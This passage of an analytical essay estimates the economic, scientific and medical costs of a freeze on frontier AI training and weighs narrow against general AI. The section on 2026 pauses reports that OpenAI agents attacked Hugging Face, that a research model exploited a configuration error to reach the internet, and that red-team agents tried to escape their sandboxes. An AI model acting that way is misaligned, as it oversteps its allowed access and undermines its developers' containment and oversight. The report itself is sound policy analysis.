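None of these forecasts covers the freeze that governments are most likely to consider, in which the strongest models stay in use but nobody trains better ones. Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks about this case in a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* In his version, people can still adjust the existing models with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them. He had not seen a great analysis of how much growth that would cost. Sytsma's Tool World is the nearest available comparison, but a poor one, because the models of 2026 already do some work on their own and Tool World's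 equations include no autonomous workers. The economy under such a freeze would therefore probably start somewhat above Tool World. How far above depends mainly on how much human work the existing models can take over with better software and more experience, which neither growth accounting nor the RAND model measures.

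## What would the first years of a freeze do to markets, firms and workers?

The growth losses described so far build up slowly. If the US lost 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, after about six years its economy would be 1.8% smaller than it would otherwise have been. A sudden stop could do the same damage much sooner. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a scenario in which a sharp fall in AI investment leaves US output 1.8% lower by 2028, according to bdnews24's *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026).

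The damage comes faster because companies have already committed money, expecting AI to keep improving. They have built data centres, borrowed, and signed multi-year contracts for chips and computing. A ban on training would leave those commitments in place but remove some of the income meant to pay for them.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending on AI infrastructure rose from 3.0% of GDP to 3.6% in a year, it would add about 0.6 points to growth. If it fell to 2.4% the next year, it would subtract about 1.2 points, even though spending would still be large. Countries that supply the equipment would bear part of the loss.

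### How much money is exposed

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That is about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger effort than building the railways, the electricity grid or the internet. The estimate appears in 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Wall Street Journal reporting. In January 2026 the IMF noted that IT investment had reached its highest share of US output since 2001, according to Financial News (2026).

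It is less clear how much of recent US growth AI investment explains. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3% for 2026, supported by AI investment, private consumption and tax cuts. But it expects the boost from AI investment to be offset because much of that spending goes to imports, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

Share prices would fall first. They depend on the profits that investors expect many years ahead, so a credible ban on better models would lower them on the day it was announced, before any company's sales changed. World Bank (2026) attributes the record valuations of AI-linked firms to expectations of large growth gains. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reported IMF figures showing that information technology companies made up 35% of the S&P 500,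 the main index of large US companies. The seven biggest technology stocks made up 33%, according to Ahram Online's *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt*, though these include Apple and Tesla, which sell mostly other things. In October 2026 the IMF said that AI-linked shares and credit account for a large share of both markets, but gave no new percentage, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026).

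The debts are closely linked to the shares. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 deals since 2023 that combined about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. In a typical arrangement, a cloud company buys a stake in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory promises to rent the cloud company's computers for years. If a treaty made the planned training illegal, the laboratory would need far less computing and might be unable to pay for what it had ordered. The cloud company would then lose both the revenue and much of the value of its stake, but would still owe what it had borrowed to build the data centre.

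Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Investors have borrowed more too. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI bets and was forced to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral. The IMF used this as an example of the danger, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish article on the IMF's stability report. Moody's chief credit officer argues, however, that the big cloud companies entered the boom with plenty of cash. That seems right for Microsoft or Alphabet, but it offers little reassurance about the weaker companies whose promised payments support the rest of the chain.

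### What the IMF expects from a fall in AI shares

The IMF's October scenario starts with disappointment over AI's productivity gains or profits. Investors lose confidence, US investment drops, Asian exports suffer and share prices fall steeply. Second-hand accounts of the damage differ. bdnews24 reports that world output ends up 1.1% lower by 2028, while 凤凰网 reports a fall of up to 1.3 points in global growth in 2028. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) repeats an earlier, milder scenario that took 0.4% off global growth. These scenarios are not forecasts, and Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, thought even the October one was unlikely to bring growth down to the level of a global recession.

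These scenarios don't describe a ban either. In the IMF's version, investors discover that AI is worth less than they paid for it. Under a freeze, existing AI would be as useful as before, which should make it easier on companies that use AI. Companies that sell training equipment would fare worse, because the law would cut off all their customers at once.

The IMF also describes a case in which AI delivers on its promise but chipmakers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise, growth slows for a while, and the productivity gains arrive later. A freeze that allowed inference but limited chip production might look more like this after a few years.

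Either version would quickly hurt Asian exporters. Trade in AI goods grew 29% between 2023 and 2025, while total trade grew 8.3%. Without AI goods, total trade would have grown only 4.6%. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. On 13 October, with no ban in prospect, a sell-off of AI shares pushed South Korea's Kospi index down 5.5% in a day, according to Republic World's *IMF Raises Its Forecast for World Growth This Year* (2026).

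### McCluskey's model of a pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modelled a pause to see how it would affect his investments and how strongly people would oppose it. In his scenario, an international agency enforces drastic limits on AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, AI progress slows by a factor of five, and other high-performance computing slows by 15% because regulators can't cleanly separate it from AI. Development resumes in 2030 at half its unregulated speed.

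| Part of the market | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

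The immediate loss is about $20 trillion. McCluskey expects companies outside AI to fall in value mainly because of panic and forced selling, then regain nearly all of their losses over the following year. They account for more than half of that year's recovery, while chipmakers and AI laboratories recover very little.

He tested how the result changes with his assumptions. If AI matters less to the economy and most of its near-term value comes from existing models, the index falls 18.9%. If AI dominates growth and most new value needs new training runs, it falls 35.9%. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a fall of 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause.

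The timing of the lost revenue explains that last result, which seems odd at first. Without a pause, AI revenue in the model grows from $930 billion in 2027 to about $200 trillion in 2040, roughly seven times the size of today's US economy. With a pause, it reaches $26 trillion in 2040. Only about $1.8 trillion of the missing revenue, well under 1% of the total before discounting, falls in the two years of the pause. Nearly all the rest comes from slower growth in the 2030s.

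So the result depends on McCluskey's assumption that economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040 without a pause. He calls this more a guess at what markets would believe in 2028 than his own forecast. None of his tables varies it, so the range of 18.9% to 35.9% leaves out the largest uncertainty. If investors in 2028 expected something like the 4.6% growth of the median run in Sytsma's Agent World, they would lose much less from a pause. In that case, share prices might already be lower, or they might be in a bubble that was going to burst anyway, though McCluskey assumes there is no bubble.

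Another reason to treat 27.8% as a rough number is that the model's summary also lists an implied loss of $840 trillion for the AI sector, more than eleven times the value of the whole index before the pause. The headline figure must therefore depend on further scaling, which appears only in the post's source code. The model also doesn't cover a freeze meant to last for decades, since even McCluskey's strictest version lets AI progress at 30% of its unregulated rate after the pause. Such a freeze would presumably make AI shares fall further.

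The IMF's figures are for output and McCluskey's are for share prices, but share losses can be crudely converted into lost output. If Americans owned all the shares and cut their spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $600 billion, about 2% of a $30 trillion economy. This ignores foreign shareholders and the fall in investment, but it is close to the IMF's 1.8%. It would be a bad couple of years, though the loss would be much smaller than the long-run losses if a freeze prevented explosive growth.

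### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have already paused some of their own training, though for much shorter periods than a freeze would. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that early evidence suggested its coming model Astra might reach a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause in training for deployment lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

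Anthropic, a rival laboratory, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Neither that article nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions a financial cost.

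This is weak evidence about a freeze. Eleven days is 1.5% of McCluskey's two years, and investors knew that OpenAI intended to start again. But the pauses suggest that a laboratory can stop and restart large-scale training without much trouble. The main economic cost of a freeze is the loss of expected future models, and a pause of a few days or weeks doesn't test the effect of that loss.

### What would soften the shock

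Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would let data centres stay in private hands and keep running old models. They accept that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but they don't estimate them. In McCluskey's model, AI revenue falls only 2% in the first year of the pause and then grows by 33%, partly because chips that no longer train models become cheap to use for inference. The AI industry would therefore survive by selling existing models, even if it were much smaller than the one its shareholders had paid for.

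Some of the hardware would still lose value. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the money spent on those connections would be mostly wasted. Inspectors could also restrict bandwidth and chip speed to make secret training harder. The surplus would shrink over time because AI chips typically last only a few years. If the treaty's governing council limited production, computing could become scarce again.

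Governments might also pay some of the owners. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could gather chips into monitored facilities under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays for it. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre would cost about $3 billion. The government could afford that, but the draft mostly avoids taking chips. Owners of small clusters might instead have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Paying for seized chips would not compensate shareholders for losses on models that nobody may train. In McCluskey's model, semiconductor companies alone lose $4.5 trillion.

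Scher and colleagues also describe introducing the treaty in stages, which would help firms finish contracts and redirect construction. It probably wouldn't help shareholders much, because share prices would fall as soon as investors believed the later stages were coming.

### Who would gain

The most obvious winners are workers whose jobs the next generation of models would have automated. ETV Bharat's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026) reports an IMF estimate that AI could affect roughly 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies. These figures include jobs that AI would improve, so they overstate how many people a freeze would protect.

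A freeze would also protect some workers much better than others. Existing models would stay legal and inference would get cheaper, so anyone whose work a 2026 model can already do might face faster automation in the first years. McCluskey expects robotics to continue almost unaffected, because it would no longer compete with training for resources, so manual workers would get little relief. People who build data centres or make AI chips would lose work immediately, and savers' pensions would fall with the index.

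Borrowers could gain a lot from a freeze. McCluskey predicts interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, because explosive growth would create a huge demand for capital. The lower rate would make mortgages cheaper and reduce interest bills for heavily indebted governments. But the 11% figure depends on the same expectation of extraordinary growth as the share losses, so borrowers would gain much less if that growth wasn't going to happen anyway.

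## What would science and medicine lose?

Share prices would fall on the day a freeze was announced, but scientists would lose out more slowly. Their computers would keep working, and only the yearly improvement would stop. The loss to each field would depend on how it uses computing.

Weather forecasting is the clearest case. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the size of the boxes in every direction takes about eight times as much arithmetic. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how quickly small errors grow, and this can multiply the work by another 50 to 100. The European weather centre shrank its boxes from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Many forecasters would like 1 km boxes, which would need about 2,000 times as much computing power.

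### How much progress came from computing

Those figures come from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), in which Thompson, Ge and Manso collected decades of records on weather forecasting, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go. For each field, they fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | What they measured | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation that computing explains | Data points |
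|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weather forecasts | Error in temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Each equal improvement required another tenfold increase in computing. That was affordable only because chips kept getting cheaper, so a hardware freeze would harm these fields more than their modest gains per increase suggest.

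The loss to weather forecasting can be estimated. The US weather agency's computing power grew about 48% a year, and in 2017 its three-day temperature forecasts had an average error of 3.0°F. Ten more years of that growth would reduce the error to about 2.4°F, while a complete halt would leave it at 3.0°F. The agency could buy more of the same machines, but matching a decade of growth would take about 51 times as many, plus the electricity to run them.

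This probably overstates the loss. Satellites and other instruments improved over the same decades, so fitting a line to computing power alone attributes their contribution to computing. Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading by pointing to engineering tests. For example, forecasters can estimate the benefit of a computer twice as fast by running the old one for twice as long. Such tests show that computing helps, but not that it accounts for 94% of the progress. The estimate also includes the new algorithms that faster machines made possible, and scientists could still improve their simulation methods under a ban on AI chips.

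The evidence for the other two rows is much weaker. The protein result rests on five systems, because nearly all of the roughly 200 papers reviewed didn't report how much computing they used. The oil result rests on one company, after three others were dropped for poor or missing data. It also implies that the success rate of drilling with the same computers falls by 14 percentage points a year. At that rate, a company that succeeded with 70% of its wells would find nothing after five years of a freeze, which is not believable.

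Forecasters would also have a way around frozen hardware. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, an AI model, learned from about four decades of weather records. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reported that GraphCast beat the best conventional system on 90% of the paper's tests and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. However, a conventional model had helped to reconstruct those records, so forecasters can't simply drop conventional simulations.

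### Which scientific models fit under the caps

A simulation trains nothing, so the FLOP caps in MIRI's draft treaty would not apply to it. They would apply to models like GraphCast. Developers often estimate training size with a rule of thumb, which *C3P* (2026), a study of models that read bacterial DNA, gives as:

training FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the pieces of data a model processes, such as single DNA letters. The protein model ESM2-150M has 150 million weights and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which took roughly 9 × 10^20 FLOP. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) treats that as a lower bound, puts the true figure at no more than about 10^21, and lists two similar models at 1.6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^21. Anyone could train models of this size without telling the authorities.

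AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about the amount of computing at which monitoring starts. The largest protein system in Thompson and colleagues' data, apparently AlphaFold 2, used 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. They calculated this by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, so the real figure is probably lower, since chips rarely run at full speed. By the same method, GraphCast, which trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips, used at most 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

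The biggest biology models would be illegal. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model that reads DNA and predicts which mutations are harmful, including in the breast cancer gene BRCA1. Its larger version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the cap, though this is approximate because Evo 2 is not a standard transformer. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the cap, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, rounds this to 10^24 on its website. At that figure the run would have been legal with approval, since the draft bans only runs that exceed the cap.

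| Model | Purpose | Training FLOP | Status under the draft, without an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M | Protein sequences | About 10^21 | Free |
| ProtBERT | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^21 | Free |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | Up to 1.2 × 10^22 | Free or monitored |
| GraphCast | Weather | Up to 2.1 × 10^22 | Probably monitored |
| Evo 2, 7 billion weights | DNA | About 10^23 | Monitored |
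| ESM3, 98 billion weights | Protein design | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Evo 2, 40 billion weights | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned |

Most scientific models are far below the cap. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP among the few for which it is known. About a fifth of the models adapt an existing one, most often from the ESM-2 family. Most of that adaptation work could continue under the draft's post-training cap.

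A cap on computing may also hold back biology models less than language models. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits biology models more than a shortage of computing does. *C3P* gives a small example from a test of finding bacterial genes that switch on together. Evo 2's 7-billion-weight version found an exact match 3.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a model about a fiftieth of its size, a difference within the margin of error. Size does help elsewhere. ESM3's developers found that larger versions solved more of the hardest protein design problems after further training.

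But the cap would become more restrictive over time. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading specialised models such as AlphaFold had recently been growing about 2.2 times a year, with a wide range of 1.1 to 7.4. At that rate, a field whose best models take 10^22 FLOP to train would reach 10^24 in about six years.

The draft's technical body could approve larger training runs for medical technology and other work that it considers safe, but the United States or China could veto any exemption. The data that inspectors must see for a medical model could include patient records and trade secrets, which they could view under supervision but not copy. The list of approved methods would have caused problems for Evo 2, because its developers used a new design that trained up to three times as fast as a transformer on very long stretches of DNA.

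### Inspectors in the machine room

The treaty would still cover physicists and climate scientists who never train AI, because of the computers they use. Scher and colleagues include "every supercomputer" in their examples of clusters that states must register. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 16 petaFLOP (16 × 10^15 operations) per second. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed it, as would the computers that BP and ExxonMobil were using for oil exploration by 2020, at 20 and 26 petaFLOP per second.

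A climate laboratory could still run any simulation it wanted, but with more paperwork. Its government would report the type, number, location and connections of its AI chips to the technical body and update the list every 90 days. Moving a chip to another site would require 14 days' notice and official approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials had supervised its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission. States would also try to keep AI chips separate from other computers. The wording exempts ancillary equipment, which probably includes the ordinary processors inside a supercomputer, but a university that keeps all its machines in one hall might have to split them up.

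Weapons laboratories would be much harder to inspect. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, simulates American nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors watch that work, and China would be just as protective of its own machines. Such sites would need special arrangements, and any of them could hide a secret training run.

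In his model on Bayesian Investor, McCluskey guesses that a two-year pause in which chips keep improving would slow other high-performance computing by 15%. Thompson and colleagues' figures imply that if computing for weather forecasts grew 15% more slowly for ten years, the three-day forecast would be less than 0.1°F worse than otherwise, compared with 0.56°F if growth stopped. Inspections would therefore harm science much less than a freeze on better hardware. Scientists might even gain in the first years, because AI companies that could no longer train new models would have spare chips.

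Even a ban limited to AI chips would affect physics, because many of the fastest scientific machines now get most of their speed from the kind of chips that train AI, though centres that run on ordinary processors could continue as before.

### What general models contributed in 2026

Scientists would also lose future general-purpose models, which a freeze would be meant to block. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include work on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, two famous topics in pure mathematics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

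Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This rules out gaps in the logic, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the result matters. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The number of new and important theorems is therefore probably a good deal smaller than 722, the number of manuscripts.

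In biology, the dispute is over how much credit AI deserves for discoveries. In September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If that account is right, most of the discovery would have happened without the model, and science would have lost only whatever time the model saved if a freeze had been in place.

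An independent test from July had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and models have improved since.

Under the draft treaty, scientists would keep today's models but would not get newer ones. Newer models would presumably be better at choosing what to work on, though nobody knows how much better.

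### How fast could medicine go?

Testing a new medicine in people takes years, whereas a mathematician can check a proof at a desk. The dispute over AI and medicine is mostly about how many of those years greater intelligence could save.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of that progress comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that more talented researchers could make them perhaps ten times as often. Biologists had known about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realize that they could use CRISPR to edit genes.

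Amodei accepts that experiments, missing data and regulation would slow AI down, so he expects a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one. He thinks clinical trials take so long mainly because most drugs work only a little, so doctors need many patients to see any effect. Covid-19 vaccines worked very well and reached the public in under a year.

The history of drug development is the best argument against Amodei. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold after inflation. Computing power grew enormously over the same period without reversing the decline, though Amodei could fairly reply that those computers could not think of new experiments.

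Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) suggests the problem was that companies test candidate drugs on cells and animals, and those tests often predict poorly what will happen in people. In their model, a small improvement in how well a test predicts human results can be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. Better predictions need data from patients, which an AI can't get by reasoning alone. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both expect AI to transform the economy, similarly argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research needs hands-on work and equipment as well as reasoning.

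Early results from AI-designed drugs fit the critics' view. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, 80% to 90% of these drugs passed, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, close to the historical average. The sample was small, and the drugs came from AI tools far weaker than those of 2026.

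Amodei's prediction therefore depends largely on whether AI can pick drugs that work. The industry group BIO reported in 2021 that about 8% of drugs entering trials win approval and that the process takes about ten and a half years on average. Speeding up the laboratory work before trials would shorten total development time only somewhat. But if AI raised the success rate to 24%, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield three times as many approved medicines, even if each one still took a decade.

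Covid-19 vaccines are a poor guide to how much faster clinical trials could go. So many people were catching the virus that researchers could compare the vaccine and placebo groups within months, and governments paid for factories before they knew the results. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would need years of follow-up however well it worked, unless scientists found an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicted the disease. AI might help them find one. Regulators could also speed up approvals during a freeze, since that doesn't require AI.

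Patients would lose little in the first decade of a freeze, because most of the drugs they would receive in that time are already in trials. Later losses could be large even if Amodei is far too optimistic. If AI only doubled the pace of medical progress, and only from the tenth year, a 30-year freeze would still mean losing 20 years of progress at today's rate.

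## How useful can AI be if it has to stay narrow?

Some of the AI that scientists would miss most, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, is already narrow. If most of AI's value came from systems like these, governments could ban general AI and lose fairly little. Some researchers expect the loss to be small, while others expect limited systems to keep falling behind. But most of this debate is about whether AI should act on its own, not whether it should be narrow.

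### Many services in place of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the most detailed case for doing without a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from what customers want, such as a self-driving car or a new spacecraft design. No single job needs every ability an AI could have, but customers need a way to get new services as new needs come up. Drexler treats developing new services as a service itself, in which AI systems interpret a request, suggest designs, and then build, test and upgrade the product. The product doesn't need to know how to develop AI. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

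Drexler's main example is translation. Each job turns one text into another and then ends. Deep knowledge of geophysics or philosophy would make a translation system better, and training it for quality and efficiency would push it to spend all its computing on translating. So a system can know a great deal about the world without having broad goals. Engineers could also test each component separately and use independent systems to check each other's work. Drexler concludes that AGI agents offer "no compelling value".

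These services aren't narrow, which is a problem for a regime that blocks AGI. Drexler writes that the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services effectively means the same as the "general" in AGI. New services would come from automated AI research, which MIRI's draft treaty would restrict wherever it improved the training of general-purpose models. Countries that followed the draft could keep many of Drexler's services but would lose some of the automated research that develops new ones cheaply.

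Since 2019, developers have also shifted to building services by training one large general model and adapting it to many jobs, which is now the usual approach. A ban on general models could therefore mean that narrow ones take more computation to build. In a hypothetical example, training a separate model for each of 100 jobs, using 10^24 FLOP each, would take 10^26 FLOP. Training one general model with 10^25 FLOP and adapting it to each job with 10^22 FLOP would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, about a ninth as much.

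### Tool AI under a cap

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would allow much more than narrow AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would put hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI to keep anyone from combining all three at top human level or above. This would still allow Tool AI, which people can control. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives a bidding bot, a small language model and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as examples of systems with only one of the three properties.

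Aguirre expects Tool AI to be "an enormous industry", because companies would improve and specialise small systems if they couldn't build bigger ones. He thinks we "may lose surprisingly little", mainly because people have barely begun to use existing models and many of the most capable systems need little computing. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, and considers this a real loss.

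To support the first reason, he quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of incredible growth. This is an opinion with no economic model behind it. It is probably easier to defend now, because a freeze would start from much stronger models. But Webb assumed that people could keep refining models of that size, and a ban on algorithm research would limit that.

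To support the second reason, Aguirre claims that AlphaFold used a 100,000th of GPT-4's FLOP. That fraction looks too small. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the upper bound of 1.2 × 10^22 for AlphaFold 2 would be about a 1,700th of that. His point still holds, because a cap could stop another GPT-4 and leave plenty of room for another AlphaFold.

He also suggests a compromise in which developers spend half of their permitted computing on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks. The resulting model might be superhuman in its speciality and near-human in general ability. Under MIRI's cap, the general half would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would forbid this design.

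### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to build general AI that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent must have intelligence, goals and the means to act to be dangerous. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and very limited means to act. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. A biologist could ask how likely a compound is to block an enzyme, then use similar estimates to choose the most informative experiment. Scientist AI could also check the actions of riskier AI agents.

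*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the predictor. Software first converts most ordinary text into records that someone made a claim, so that the predictor learns to explain human statements without imitating them. Training then rewards it for approximating the probabilities that the data support, and never for the results of using its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 1,000 with it. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. A low threshold would make the system less useful in fields like virology, where many valuable answers carry some risk.

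The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that the predictor would be as useful as an ordinary model. Bengio and his co-authors say that competitive performance depends on separate premises, and they list requirements for converting text but don't provide a working algorithm. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, predicts faster research in medicine and climate science. LawZero also says it is now working on agentic extensions, which suggests that it doesn't expect prediction alone to meet every need.

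A narrow-only rule would probably also ban Scientist AI, since people could ask it about anything. Drexler, Aguirre and Bengio therefore make a much stronger case that the world could do without autonomous general agents than that it could do without general models.

### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that AI limited to advice can't keep up with AI that acts, first because it is slower. A trading program that waits for human approval has the same kind of bottleneck that limits growth when some work still needs people. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and chess programs play as teams, grandmasters initially chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 teams were increasingly losing through human mistakes, including misclicks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds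 It, adds that companies are making their AIs into agents because users want agents.

Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better. An agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a part fails, to within 1% of the possible range. She would need roughly 100 tests at random temperatures. If she chose each temperature based on the previous result, she could halve the remaining range every time and finish in seven tests. Gwern's main example from AI is AlphaGo, which reached about professional level by learning from human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

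The argument about speed is convincing for trading and much of software, where the human is often the slowest step. It applies much less to medicine, where clinical trials take up most of the time.

The argument about learning is weaker than it seems, because many of Gwern's "actions" happen inside the computer. A program can choose its own training examples without being allowed to send emails or spend money. AlphaGo was a narrow agent, so a narrow-only rule could allow it to play against itself. Bengio and Cohen's paper suggests that people might safely operate narrow agents, such as self-driving cars or drug discovery robots, if their abilities were limited enough. Gwern's case is therefore strongest against Scientist AI and other systems that only advise.

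### What the bitter lesson covers

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made the best-known argument against hand-built AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that use more computing eventually win by a large margin. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

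The winning systems described in Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" were all specialised, though people often use the essay to predict that general models will replace specialised ones. Sutton was writing about the methods researchers use to build systems, and a general method can produce a program that only plays Go. Narrow AI is compatible with the bitter lesson as long as its developers can use learning, search and plenty of computing power.

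A hardware freeze would weaken this kind of AI if Sutton is right that general methods ultimately win because computing keeps getting cheaper. He writes that if the available computing were constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. Researchers under a freeze would therefore have good reason to go back to building expert knowledge into their programs, an approach that Sutton says helps at first and then plateaus. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems Sutton's lesson applies to, and results from individual fields suggest a partial answer.

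### How specialised and general systems compare

General models have done best in tests that use text, code or mathematics.

| Test | Specialised system | General system |
|---|---|---|
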